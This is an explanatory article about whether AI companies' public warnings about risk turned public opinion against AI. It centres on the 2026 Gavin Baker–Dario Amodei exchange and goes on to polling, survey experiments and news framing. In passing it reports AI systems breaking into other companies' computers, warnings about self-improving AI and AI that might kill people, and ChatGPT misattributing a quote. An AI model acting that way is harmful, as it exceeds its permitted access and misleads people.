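# AI Companies' Warnings and Public Opinion: The Debate over Talking About Danger and Benefit

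## The claim that AI companies frightened the public

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have warned for years that their technology could do serious harm. Over the same period the public, especially in the United States, has become more worried than hopeful about AI. Some investors, executives and commentators blame the warnings, arguing that the companies frightened people needlessly and should have talked about AI's benefits. Others reply that people distrusted technology companies long before anyone warned them about AI, and that keeping quiet about a danger helps no one.

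### The exchange between Baker and Amodei

Both positions appeared in an August 2026 argument between Gavin Baker and Dario Amodei. Baker is managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, an American hedge fund. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese account of the argument, describes him as a technology investor who invested early in SpaceX and often appears on the business podcast *All-In*. One of the podcast's four hosts is David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar". Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

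The dispute began with a rumour that Baker repeated on the *All-In* episode of 14 August. He said that several people he trusted had heard Amodei say that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, but added that he would probably not bet on it. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, also denied it. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight but wrote, in the post that Amodei later answered, that many people found the rumour believable because "it is consistent with Dario's public messaging".

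Baker's larger complaint was about Amodei's messaging. He held that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI, and that this hostility fed local opposition to data centres, the large computer sites on which AI runs. Kahn reports that Baker feared this would make business harder for AI companies and put American leadership in AI at risk. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* adds that Baker also criticised Amodei's push for stricter regulation, which he thought had failed and could end up fuelling the opposition to data centres. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) quotes Baker's call for Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Baker wanted him to say more about benefits such as advances in medicine, but did not ask him to give up on regulation altogether.

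Amodei answered on 15 August in two long posts on X, a site he seldom uses. The first dealt with regulation, and in the second he denied that his messages had been disproportionately negative, calling them "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) also reports his complaint that clips on social media make him sound gloomier than he is because gloomy clips attract clicks. He granted that public opinion of AI is poor and considered this a serious problem, but he did not think it was "primarily caused by me or any other AI leader warning about AI's risks" (Willison, 2026, reproduces the full passage). He attributed it to a decades-old distrust of companies and governments.

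Baker said that the warnings helped to drive the backlash, and Amodei said that they were not its main cause. Both could be right. If the warnings accounted for a fifth of the public's worry, for example, they would have done damage even though most of the worry came from elsewhere. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how large the effect was, and neither man offered a measurement.

Baker and Amodei each have a stake in the answer. Baker, a technology investor, stands to gain if data centres are built quickly, and he has argued elsewhere that the AI industry risks building too little computing capacity rather than too much. He was an early investor in SpaceX, which he counts as part of that industry. Amodei's interests are less clear. Anthropic, his company, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, so a general dislike of AI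 could cost it a great deal. But Sacks accuses it of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the companies they are meant to govern. He says Anthropic spreads fear so that the government will adopt rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei replied that the company tries to design its proposals to slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and cited SB 53, a Californian law that exempts firms below a $500 million threshold. Amodei's motive does not settle whether the warnings frightened the public, since sincere and cynical warnings alike can frighten people or leave them unmoved.

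Baker has also named other causes. In a podcast interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said that an organised and funded campaign, much of it spread through TikTok, was behind the opposition to data centres. 龙 reports in *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker：数据中心正创造大量高薪蓝领就业* that he also blamed the whole industry for failing to tell people what data centres do for ordinary Americans. Both explanations are compatible with the one he gave on *All-In*, but if Amodei spoke more cheerfully, that would only remove frightening stories. It would not end a funded campaign or supply the missing good stories.

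### What the warnings are about

Here, *developer* means a company that builds the most capable AI models, including its leaders when they speak in public. Developers' public statements differ, and they warn of several kinds of danger.

The gravest warning is about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Amodei came close to this warning in June 2026, when he wrote that the most powerful systems might some day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes or cars. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes the line as an example of doom that suits his business. A second kind of warning is about misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A third is about work. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate a large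 share of white-collar jobs, though Ma notes that he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both softened their tone as their companies prepare to go public. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) describes the criticism of Amodei as being about jobs and the concentration of power, and does not mention extinction.

A claim that the warnings frightened people needs to specify which warnings, because there is no reason to expect people to react to all of them in the same way. A warning about jobs concerns listeners' own income, and they may already know someone who has lost work. Extinction is harder to picture and easier to dismiss as science fiction. Misuse has a human culprit, so listeners may want police action rather than a slower AI industry.

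A *risk message* is a public statement that AI may cause harm, and a *benefit message* is a public statement of the good it does or may do. A benefit message is *concrete* if it names a result that people can check. "AI will cure cancer" is not concrete, and Amodei himself calls it a cliché that most people take for deception. Baker's claim that a data centre can multiply a small town's tax revenue by ten is concrete, because anyone with the town's accounts can check it. Baker's model for the industry is Sheryl Sandberg, a former senior executive at Meta, who used the company's earnings calls in its early years as a public company to describe small businesses it had helped.

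*Framing* means presenting a subject so that some of its aspects stand out, and it can work without any explicit warning. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that Amodei, by repeatedly linking Anthropic with "safety", implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe, even while he is trying to reassure people. If so, counting gloomy and hopeful sentences would miss part of the effect. Framing differs from informing because it changes only the emphasis. Saying that a model passed 98 of 100 safety tests conveys the same fact as saying that it failed two of them. A warning about a danger people had never heard of gives them new information, and their worry may then be sensible.

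### Five steps

The claim that developers needlessly frightened the public has at least five parts, each of which could be checked separately.

1. Developers spoke more of danger than of benefit. Amodei denies it, and points out that he has written one major essay on each.
2. This reached the public. Most people do not read long essays by chief executives, so what counts is what news reports, clips and conversation passed on.
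3. It changed what people believed about AI, or how far they trusted its makers. These are separate outcomes. A listener could become more afraid of AI and at the same time think better of the company that was frank about it.
4. The change was large beside other causes, such as lost jobs, bad experiences with AI products, or an older distrust of technology companies.
5. The fear exceeded the danger.

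The claim holds only if all five are true. If the first is false, and developers gave both sides equal time but only the alarming half spread, the public might still be frightened. But the fault would lie largely with whoever cut the clips, and asking developers to be more positive might change little. If the fourth is false, the warnings did some harm, but a different message would have left public opinion roughly where it is. If the fifth is false, people became worried because there was reason to worry, and the warnings served their purpose.

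A chain of this kind is less likely to be true than any one of its steps. If someone gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, she should give the whole claim a chance of 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a person can find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

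Amodei's reply addresses most steps in the chain. He disputes the first outright, complains about the second when he mentions clips, and rejects the fourth. On the fifth, he says that people "instinctively understand" that the risks are real. He says least about the third, and it would be awkward for him to deny that warnings can change minds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wrote his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, to jar others and provoke a public debate, because he thought the government, technology companies and the public were all underestimating what could go wrong. The essay is more measured than its critics suggest, and recommends limited rules until there is evidence for stronger ones.

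### Polls and survey experiments

Two kinds of evidence bear on steps three and four, and people on both sides tend to draw stronger conclusions than either kind supports.

An opinion poll estimates what a population thinks by asking a sample of people the same questions. The sample has to resemble the population, and pollsters usually correct for groups that answer too rarely. Even then, chance affects the result. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is roughly 3 percentage points either way. The margin on a change between two such polls is wider, a little over 4 points, so a 2-point rise in worry from one year to the next may be due to chance alone.

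A single poll can show how people feel about AI but not why. Fortune cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Baker can take the figure as damage done by the warnings, and Amodei can take it as proof of a long-standing distrust. Repeated polls are better because they show when opinion changed. But during the years in which developers issued warnings, chatbots also came into daily use, employers talked of replacing staff, and data centres went up near people's homes. The warnings or any of these changes could explain a rise in worry over that time. A finding that people who have heard the warnings worry more is also weak evidence, since worried people may be more likely to seek out warnings. Asking respondents for their reasons is unreliable too, because people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

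Polls can still provide evidence against the claim that the warnings frightened the public. If worry rose before the warnings became prominent, or rose just as fast among people who had never heard them, the warnings cannot be the main explanation.

A survey experiment can directly test whether a message changes people's opinions. The researcher randomly divides people into groups, shows each group a different message and then asks everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything but the message, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the message. For example, 1,000 people might read a developer's warning about extinction while another 1,000 read a text on an unrelated subject. If 60% of the first group and 52% of the second then say that AI worries them, the estimated effect of the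 warning is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

This is good evidence that the message *can* raise worry. Estimating how much it raised worry nationally also requires knowing at least how many people came across it and how much of the effect lasted. If 30% of the public came across the warning and half of the effect remained after a few months, the 8 points would shrink to 8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.2 points nationally. If worry had risen by 15 points over the same period, the warning would explain less than a tenth of the rise.

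The sum could be too high or too low. Experiments overstate the effect of a text because the researcher puts it in front of people, whereas at home they scroll past it or hear someone contradict it an hour later. But a person may also meet similar warnings dozens of times over several years, and an experiment with one short text does not capture their combined effect. By 2026, many people in the comparison group will also have heard already that AI might be dangerous, so the experiment measures only what one more warning adds. It could therefore find a small effect today even if early warnings had a large one.

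Polls can measure how afraid people are, and experiments can show what made them more afraid, but neither can establish step five, that people are *too* afraid. That depends on how dangerous AI is, which has to be judged from evidence about the technology and the harm it does.

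## What developers said about danger and benefit, and what reached the public

Amodei cites two long essays, one about AI's benefits and one about its risks, as evidence that his messages are balanced. His critics cite a longer record of podcasts, Senate testimony, technical reports and blog posts from several companies, going back to 2015, before OpenAI had a product to sell.

### From 2015 to the extinction statement

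In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would emerge in the meantime (Gizmodo, *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*). He may well have been joking, but that year he also wrote a blog post on why people should fear machine intelligence (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement*, 2025). *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025) traces OpenAI's founding to another fear, that one company, presumably Google, would end up controlling the most powerful systems.

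In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, but developers have since announced other models while explaining why the public cannot have them. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model skilled at cybersecurity, saying that criminals might misuse it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping*, OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own.

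ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, gave such warnings a far larger audience. In 2023 Altman described the bad case on the StrictlyVC podcast as "lights out for all of us", and he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes both remarks. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the technical report had a section on how people might misuse it to make bombs or mix dangerous chemicals.

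The best-known warning followed in May 2023. In a single 22-word sentence, its signatories called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The sentence does not mention benefits or explain how AI might kill anyone, and its brevity made it easy to repeat. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was using its wording.

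The extinction statement is perhaps the strongest evidence in the case against developers, but it was only partly theirs. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published it, and hundreds of people signed it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points out that the signatories included many of the field's most notable scientists. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* nevertheless attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that technology executives are prominent in this debate but far from alone in it.

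### The forecast about office jobs

The next two major essays by developers were hopeful. In September 2024, Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, in which he imagined a lamplighter from an earlier century amazed by today's prosperity. The following month, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, and could even contribute to peace. He later explained that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which he thought both enthusiasts and safety advocates had failed to do.

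In a May 2025 interview that people still bring up, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He said companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" this. He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and the budget is balanced, but a fifth of people have no work. As a remedy, he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model.

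Other developers made similar forecasts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could do a mid-level engineer's work. Altman said on his brother's podcast in mid-2025 that "a lot of jobs will go away", but he expected people to find new things to do, as they always had. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further than Amodei, predicting that AI would automate most of the tasks white-collar workers do within a year to 18 months (Angelo, 2026).

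In the spring of 2026, Amodei and Altman softened their tone on jobs. Amodei had repeated his warning in his January essay on risks, and in April he still spoke of a possible "serious employment crisis", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). But in early May he argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's day, and the worker becomes about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a change of narrative. On 26 May, Altman told the head of an Australian bank that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and was "delighted" about it. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. But he said it had seemed to him a real risk that people should discuss, and that it might still come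 true.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and several journalists connected the offerings to the companies' softer statements about job losses. The headline of Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (2026) mentioned the share offerings. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) added consumers' growing dislike of AI as a second motive. eNCA's *AI chiefs walk back job apocalypse warnings* described the earlier statements as coming back to haunt the industry.

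The softer tone in May 2026 is consistent both with wanting a successful share offering and with the reason Altman gave, that the job losses had not arrived, so it does not by itself show which motive was behind it. Rogelberg notes that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no significant change in the mix of occupations or in how long people stayed unemployed in the jobs most exposed to AI. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) presents the essay as a rebuttal of his employer's warnings.

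### The warnings of September 2026

The share offerings make it harder to explain what developers said about catastrophe, because developers did not soften those warnings. In June 2026, a month after his reassuring words on jobs, Amodei (2026) compared AI's effect on policy with nuclear weapons' effect on geopolitics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

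In early September, OpenAI published several blog posts expressing worry about AI over a single weekend. In one, *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said the world had done little to prepare for it. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, considered these posts similar in substance to what came next.

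On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote of both companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his own estimate of the chance above 10% within the next decade. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but set out how Anthropic would continue building AI.

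Anthropic agreed that its product might kill everyone only weeks before its share offering, when a company intent on soothing investors would have been unlikely to say so. The agreement also drew criticism from Senator Bernie Moreno, who wrote to Amodei in October to complain of an "alarmist approach" and of "panic-inducing" comments, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Frightening talk about a product's power may also impress investors, and Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast on communications, told Axios that AI executives' predictions are "part fundraising". But if investors reward both reassurance and alarm, the share offering does little to explain why Anthropic chose one over the other.

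### Benefit messages and differences between companies

A list of warnings makes developers sound gloomier than they are, because it leaves out their optimistic advertising. Several AI companies advertised during the 2026 Super Bowl, the most expensive advertising slot on American television. Rob Walker, who writes the Fast Company column on AI's "brand problem", remembers slogans such as "You can just build things", but thought them too grand to make a lasting impression. He found the everyday messages too small. At about the time the companies were warning of dangerous cybersecurity tools, he received a promotional email from ChatGPT suggesting that he let it "draft a kind text asking to reschedule" a meeting.

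Walker thought the industry had better examples of AI's benefits than the ones it was using. AI tools help doctors detect early cancers, and researchers at Google DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting the structures of proteins. Unlike critics who said companies talked only of danger, Walker found plenty of messages about benefit, but he thought they were vague or trivial when they could have been concrete.

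Developers also say different things to different listeners. Amodei gave his May 2025 interview to Axios after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code. In June 2026 the journalist Nick Gillespie remarked that people, Anthropic included, were "freaking out over AI", then asked Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, for AI's biggest selling point (Gillespie 2026, *Is AI Really Taking All the Jobs?*). Clark divided the benefits into those for individuals, the economy and science, and began with an expert teacher that anyone can consult for free.

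The companies have also differed in how they talk about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were founded partly out of concern for safety, have issued the gravest warnings. Google has been more optimistic, even though Hassabis signed the extinction statement. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI "more profound" than electricity or fire in 2018, and its early advertisements showed a father messaging his daughter. Axios quotes one observer who thinks Google and Microsoft have an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic because their communications are "more savvy". In a 2024 podcast interview that the Future of Life Institute quotes, Zuckerberg acknowledged that worries about bioweapons made sense, but he called AI deception one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and preferred to focus on risks that Meta already saw.

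The leaders of the other large technology companies have mostly played down talk of extinction. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, does not even expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The phrase "AI companies warned" usually refers to two companies and a handful of people in them, so most of the industry did not issue the warnings that may have frightened the public.

### Counting danger and benefit

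Baker and Amodei disagree about whether developers have spoken more of danger than of benefit. Counting developers' statements should answer the question, but no study has yet done so. Researchers have begun to study AI discourse on a large scale, though *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes this body of research as still relatively small.

The nearest attempt covers only OpenAI. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo counted how often certain words appeared each year in 424 articles published on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The phrase "benefitting humanity" never appeared more than 18 times in a year. They concluded that safety and risk dominate OpenAI's public communication.

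These figures are a weak guide to the balance between danger and benefit, which they put at about sixty to one. Wilfley and colleagues were studying how OpenAI uses the vocabulary of ethics, so they did not need to count benefits properly. A post about a tool that helps nurses with paperwork may describe a benefit without using the stock phrase "benefitting humanity". The word "safety" is also often reassuring. By mid-2025 it appeared mostly in phrases such as "safety testing" and "safety check", and a reader who learns that a company has tested its model may worry less. The yearly totals also depend on how much OpenAI published that year.

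Counting articles instead of words gives a different impression. By July 2025 OpenAI had tagged 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety" and 38 of its news articles "Safety". So at most 90 of its 424 articles, or about 21%, carried a safety tag, and the rest were officially about something else. The tags are unreliable because OpenAI has changed them over time, and an article without one may still mention risks.

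Close readings of company texts also suggest that a text can use the word "risk" often without being mainly frightening. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 25 texts per company and finds that the companies present themselves as authorities on safety. Anthropic compares AI with nuclear power stations, which have continuous radiation monitoring, and with new aircraft, which undergo test flights. These comparisons suggest both danger and oversight. *Rizika umělé inteligence v diskurzu technologických firem* (2026), a Charles University thesis, covers 143 texts from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It finds that the companies use the word "risk" very often, but adopt their critics' language while leaving out whatever would threaten their own position. Molina Avila likewise found that OpenAI presents AI both as a source of catastrophe and as the solution to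 humanity's greatest problems, and argued that this draws attention away from present harms such as bias. All three studies are interpretive and do not count mentions of danger against mentions of benefit.

A sound count of developers' statements about danger and benefit would first need a complete list of texts from all the large developers: their websites, advertisements and promotional emails, and their leaders' essays, interviews, testimony and social media posts. Omitting the advertisements would overstate any company's emphasis on danger, and omitting the interviews would understate it. Where there are too many texts to read, researchers should draw a random sample from each type. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how people describe language models in health care, set a useful precedent by comparing five channels of public discourse and drawing part of its sample equally from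 each.

The best unit to code is probably the sentence, because an article can describe both benefits and dangers, and a single word has too little context. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) shows that coding by sentence is practical. It took 495 sentences about AI from the annual reports of 50 American companies, discarded headings and vague remarks, and classified the remaining 444 by the kind of risk they described. A study of developers should also have categories for benefits, reassurance ("we tested the model for this"), and plain claims about what a model can do.

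The last category would cause the most trouble. A finance director might hear Zuckerberg's remark about an AI that does an engineer's work as a benefit, while the engineer would hear a threat. Coders could mark such sentences as ambiguous, or the researchers could ask a sample of ordinary readers how they interpret them. Either would be better than leaving the decision to someone who already has an opinion of Amodei.

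At least two people should therefore code every sentence separately, from written rules and without knowing which company it came from. Researchers usually report how far coders agree beyond what chance would produce, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of sentences on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of sentences and would agree on 55% by chance, then κ is 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67, which most researchers would consider acceptable but not impressive. A language model could then code the remaining texts, if the researchers had checked its answers against the human ones.

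Such a count would settle what developers said. To learn what reached the public, the researchers would also have to weight each text by its audience. Suppose that text i contains an amount dᵢ of danger and bᵢ of benefit, and that rᵢ people take it in. The share of danger in what people encountered is then

Σ rᵢdᵢ / Σ rᵢ(dᵢ + bᵢ)

Weighting statements by audience size can greatly change the balance between danger and benefit. Suppose a chief executive publishes two essays of equal length, one on benefits and one on risks. A million people read the benefit essay. Hardly anyone reads the risk essay, but 20 million people watch a clip of its most alarming passage. Count each reading or viewing as one encounter. Danger then makes up about 95% (20/21) of what the public encountered, though only half of what the executive wrote. Both the executive who claims to be balanced and the person who reports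 hearing almost only about danger could be telling the truth.

Measuring exposure in minutes instead of encounters lowers danger's share. If the average reader spends 30 minutes on the benefit essay and the clip lasts 30 seconds, the public spends 30 million minutes on benefits and 10 million on danger, so danger's share falls to 25%. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether half an hour of reading changes a mind more than half a minute of video. Counting content cannot determine that.

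### The reach of a single post

Warnings about AI have reached audiences of very different sizes. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with the warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views in 48 hours. Seven months later Coxon's first post had 159 million views by Newton's count on 10 September, and paddo put the figure at 169 million three days later. Hubinger's reply drew 41 million. He had been saying much the same for years, and told an audience in 2022 that an AI that thought it could kill people might well do so.

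| Post on X | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 159 million by 10 September |
| Hubinger replies to Coxon | September 2026 | 41 million |

The three resignations carried similar warnings, but the largest audience was more than a hundred times the smallest. A study of the wording alone would not show this difference. The view counts overstate how many Americans read the posts, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, even if the user scrolls past it. One person can account for several views, and many viewers live outside the United States. But newspapers and broadcasters also took the story to people who never use X. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), for example, carried the Associated Press report.

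In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) finds little in Coxon's argument itself to explain why it drew so much attention. Several more senior people had said similar things before him. But Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon in public, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Opposition to data centres had also become a majority position in February and March 2026, so Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry.

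Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. Each repetition persuades a few more people to repeat it. A cascade can start by accident, depending on which large accounts happen to share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence of whether he was right.

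Coxon's post is poor evidence for Baker's complaint. Baker complained in August, so he cannot have been describing the effects of a September post. Coxon also wasn't speaking for a developer. He was accusing two of them, and he might have been angrier if Amodei had been more cheerful. Hubinger and Amodei, however, were speaking as leaders at Anthropic when they replied.

### How the news selects

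Coverage of Amodei's most famous forecast gives some support to his complaint about clips. Axios headlined its May 2025 interview with him "A white-collar bloodbath". The word "bloodbath" does not appear in his quoted remarks, but a year later Axios described him as having "warned of a white-collar bloodbath". Morris (2025) retold the interview in Fortune on the day it took place. He opened by saying Amodei was warning that "your fears about AI taking people's jobs are absolutely correct", and put the forecasts of lost jobs and 20% unemployment in the summary at the top.

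Later accounts also dropped a qualification. Amodei had spoken of half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, but by 2026 both Rogelberg and Ma were writing that he had predicted the loss of 50% of white-collar jobs, a far larger claim. Neither had any obvious wish to mislead. Reporters have to shorten what people say, and they tend to cut first the words that made a forecast less frightening.

Old remarks also resurface, sometimes with their wording changed. Altman's line about the end of the world was eleven years old when Gizmodo and Capital Brief used it against him, and Capital Brief's version lacks the hesitant "sort of". Gizmodo's writer also asked ChatGPT what Altman had said about existential threats on Joe Rogan's podcast. ChatGPT attributed to him the phrase "lights-out wrong", which does not appear in the transcript, though he had said something close to it on a different show.

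News coverage of AI has often been more hopeful than fearful. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) examined coverage from March to October 2020. They found a "social progress" frame, in which a technology solves problems and improves life, in 55% of the coverage, and a "Pandora's box" frame, in which it runs out of control, in 33%. Several earlier studies that they cite also found more hope than fear. One of these, by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, covered thirty years of the *New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for benefits such as better health care. Brewer and colleagues point out that journalistic habits can push coverage in either direction, since dramatic benefits and dramatic dangers both make good headlines.

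These studies predate ChatGPT. Journalists have had much more to report since then, including layoffs and AI systems that broke into other companies' computers, and coverage may well have become more negative. If it has, the cause could be the developers' warnings, the events themselves, or a change in what editors think readers want. Counting headlines would not distinguish among these causes.

### Voices outside the companies

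People had heard that AI might be dangerous long before any developer told them. The 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey* featured a murderous computer, HAL 9000, and machines turn on humanity in the later *Terminator* and *Matrix* films. Brewer and colleagues note that films also offer friendly machines, such as Data in *Star Trek*, and that nobody has shown systematically which kind is more common. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent during the peak of worry in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and that their religious-sounding language had made a backlash inevitable.

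Scientists and politicians have also issued warnings, and would have done so even if Amodei had talked more about medicine. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Steve Bannon, a broadcaster and former adviser to President Trump, told Axios in May 2025 that AI's effect on jobs would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential election.

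But many of the outsiders draw their authority from the companies. Hinton was worth listening to partly because he had worked at Google, and Coxon because he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a statement that Newton quotes, Sanders argued for the bill by pointing out that the companies' own chiefs admit they don't fully understand what they are building. Voters who had never read an essay by Amodei could hear about his admissions from a politician who wanted to stop him.

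## How risk and benefit messages change beliefs about AI

Researchers have tested messages about AI in survey experiments since at least 2021. In these experiments, warnings make people more worried, though usually only a little, and hopeful messages tend to reduce worry by even less. The effect of a warning depends greatly on the kind of danger it describes. Extinction, the subject of the developers' gravest warnings, came last in two tests of which dangers make people want to act.

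### Headlines about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested warnings about existential risk in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and nobody took part twice.

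Three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded.

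Participants then rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
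|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
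| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would on average fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

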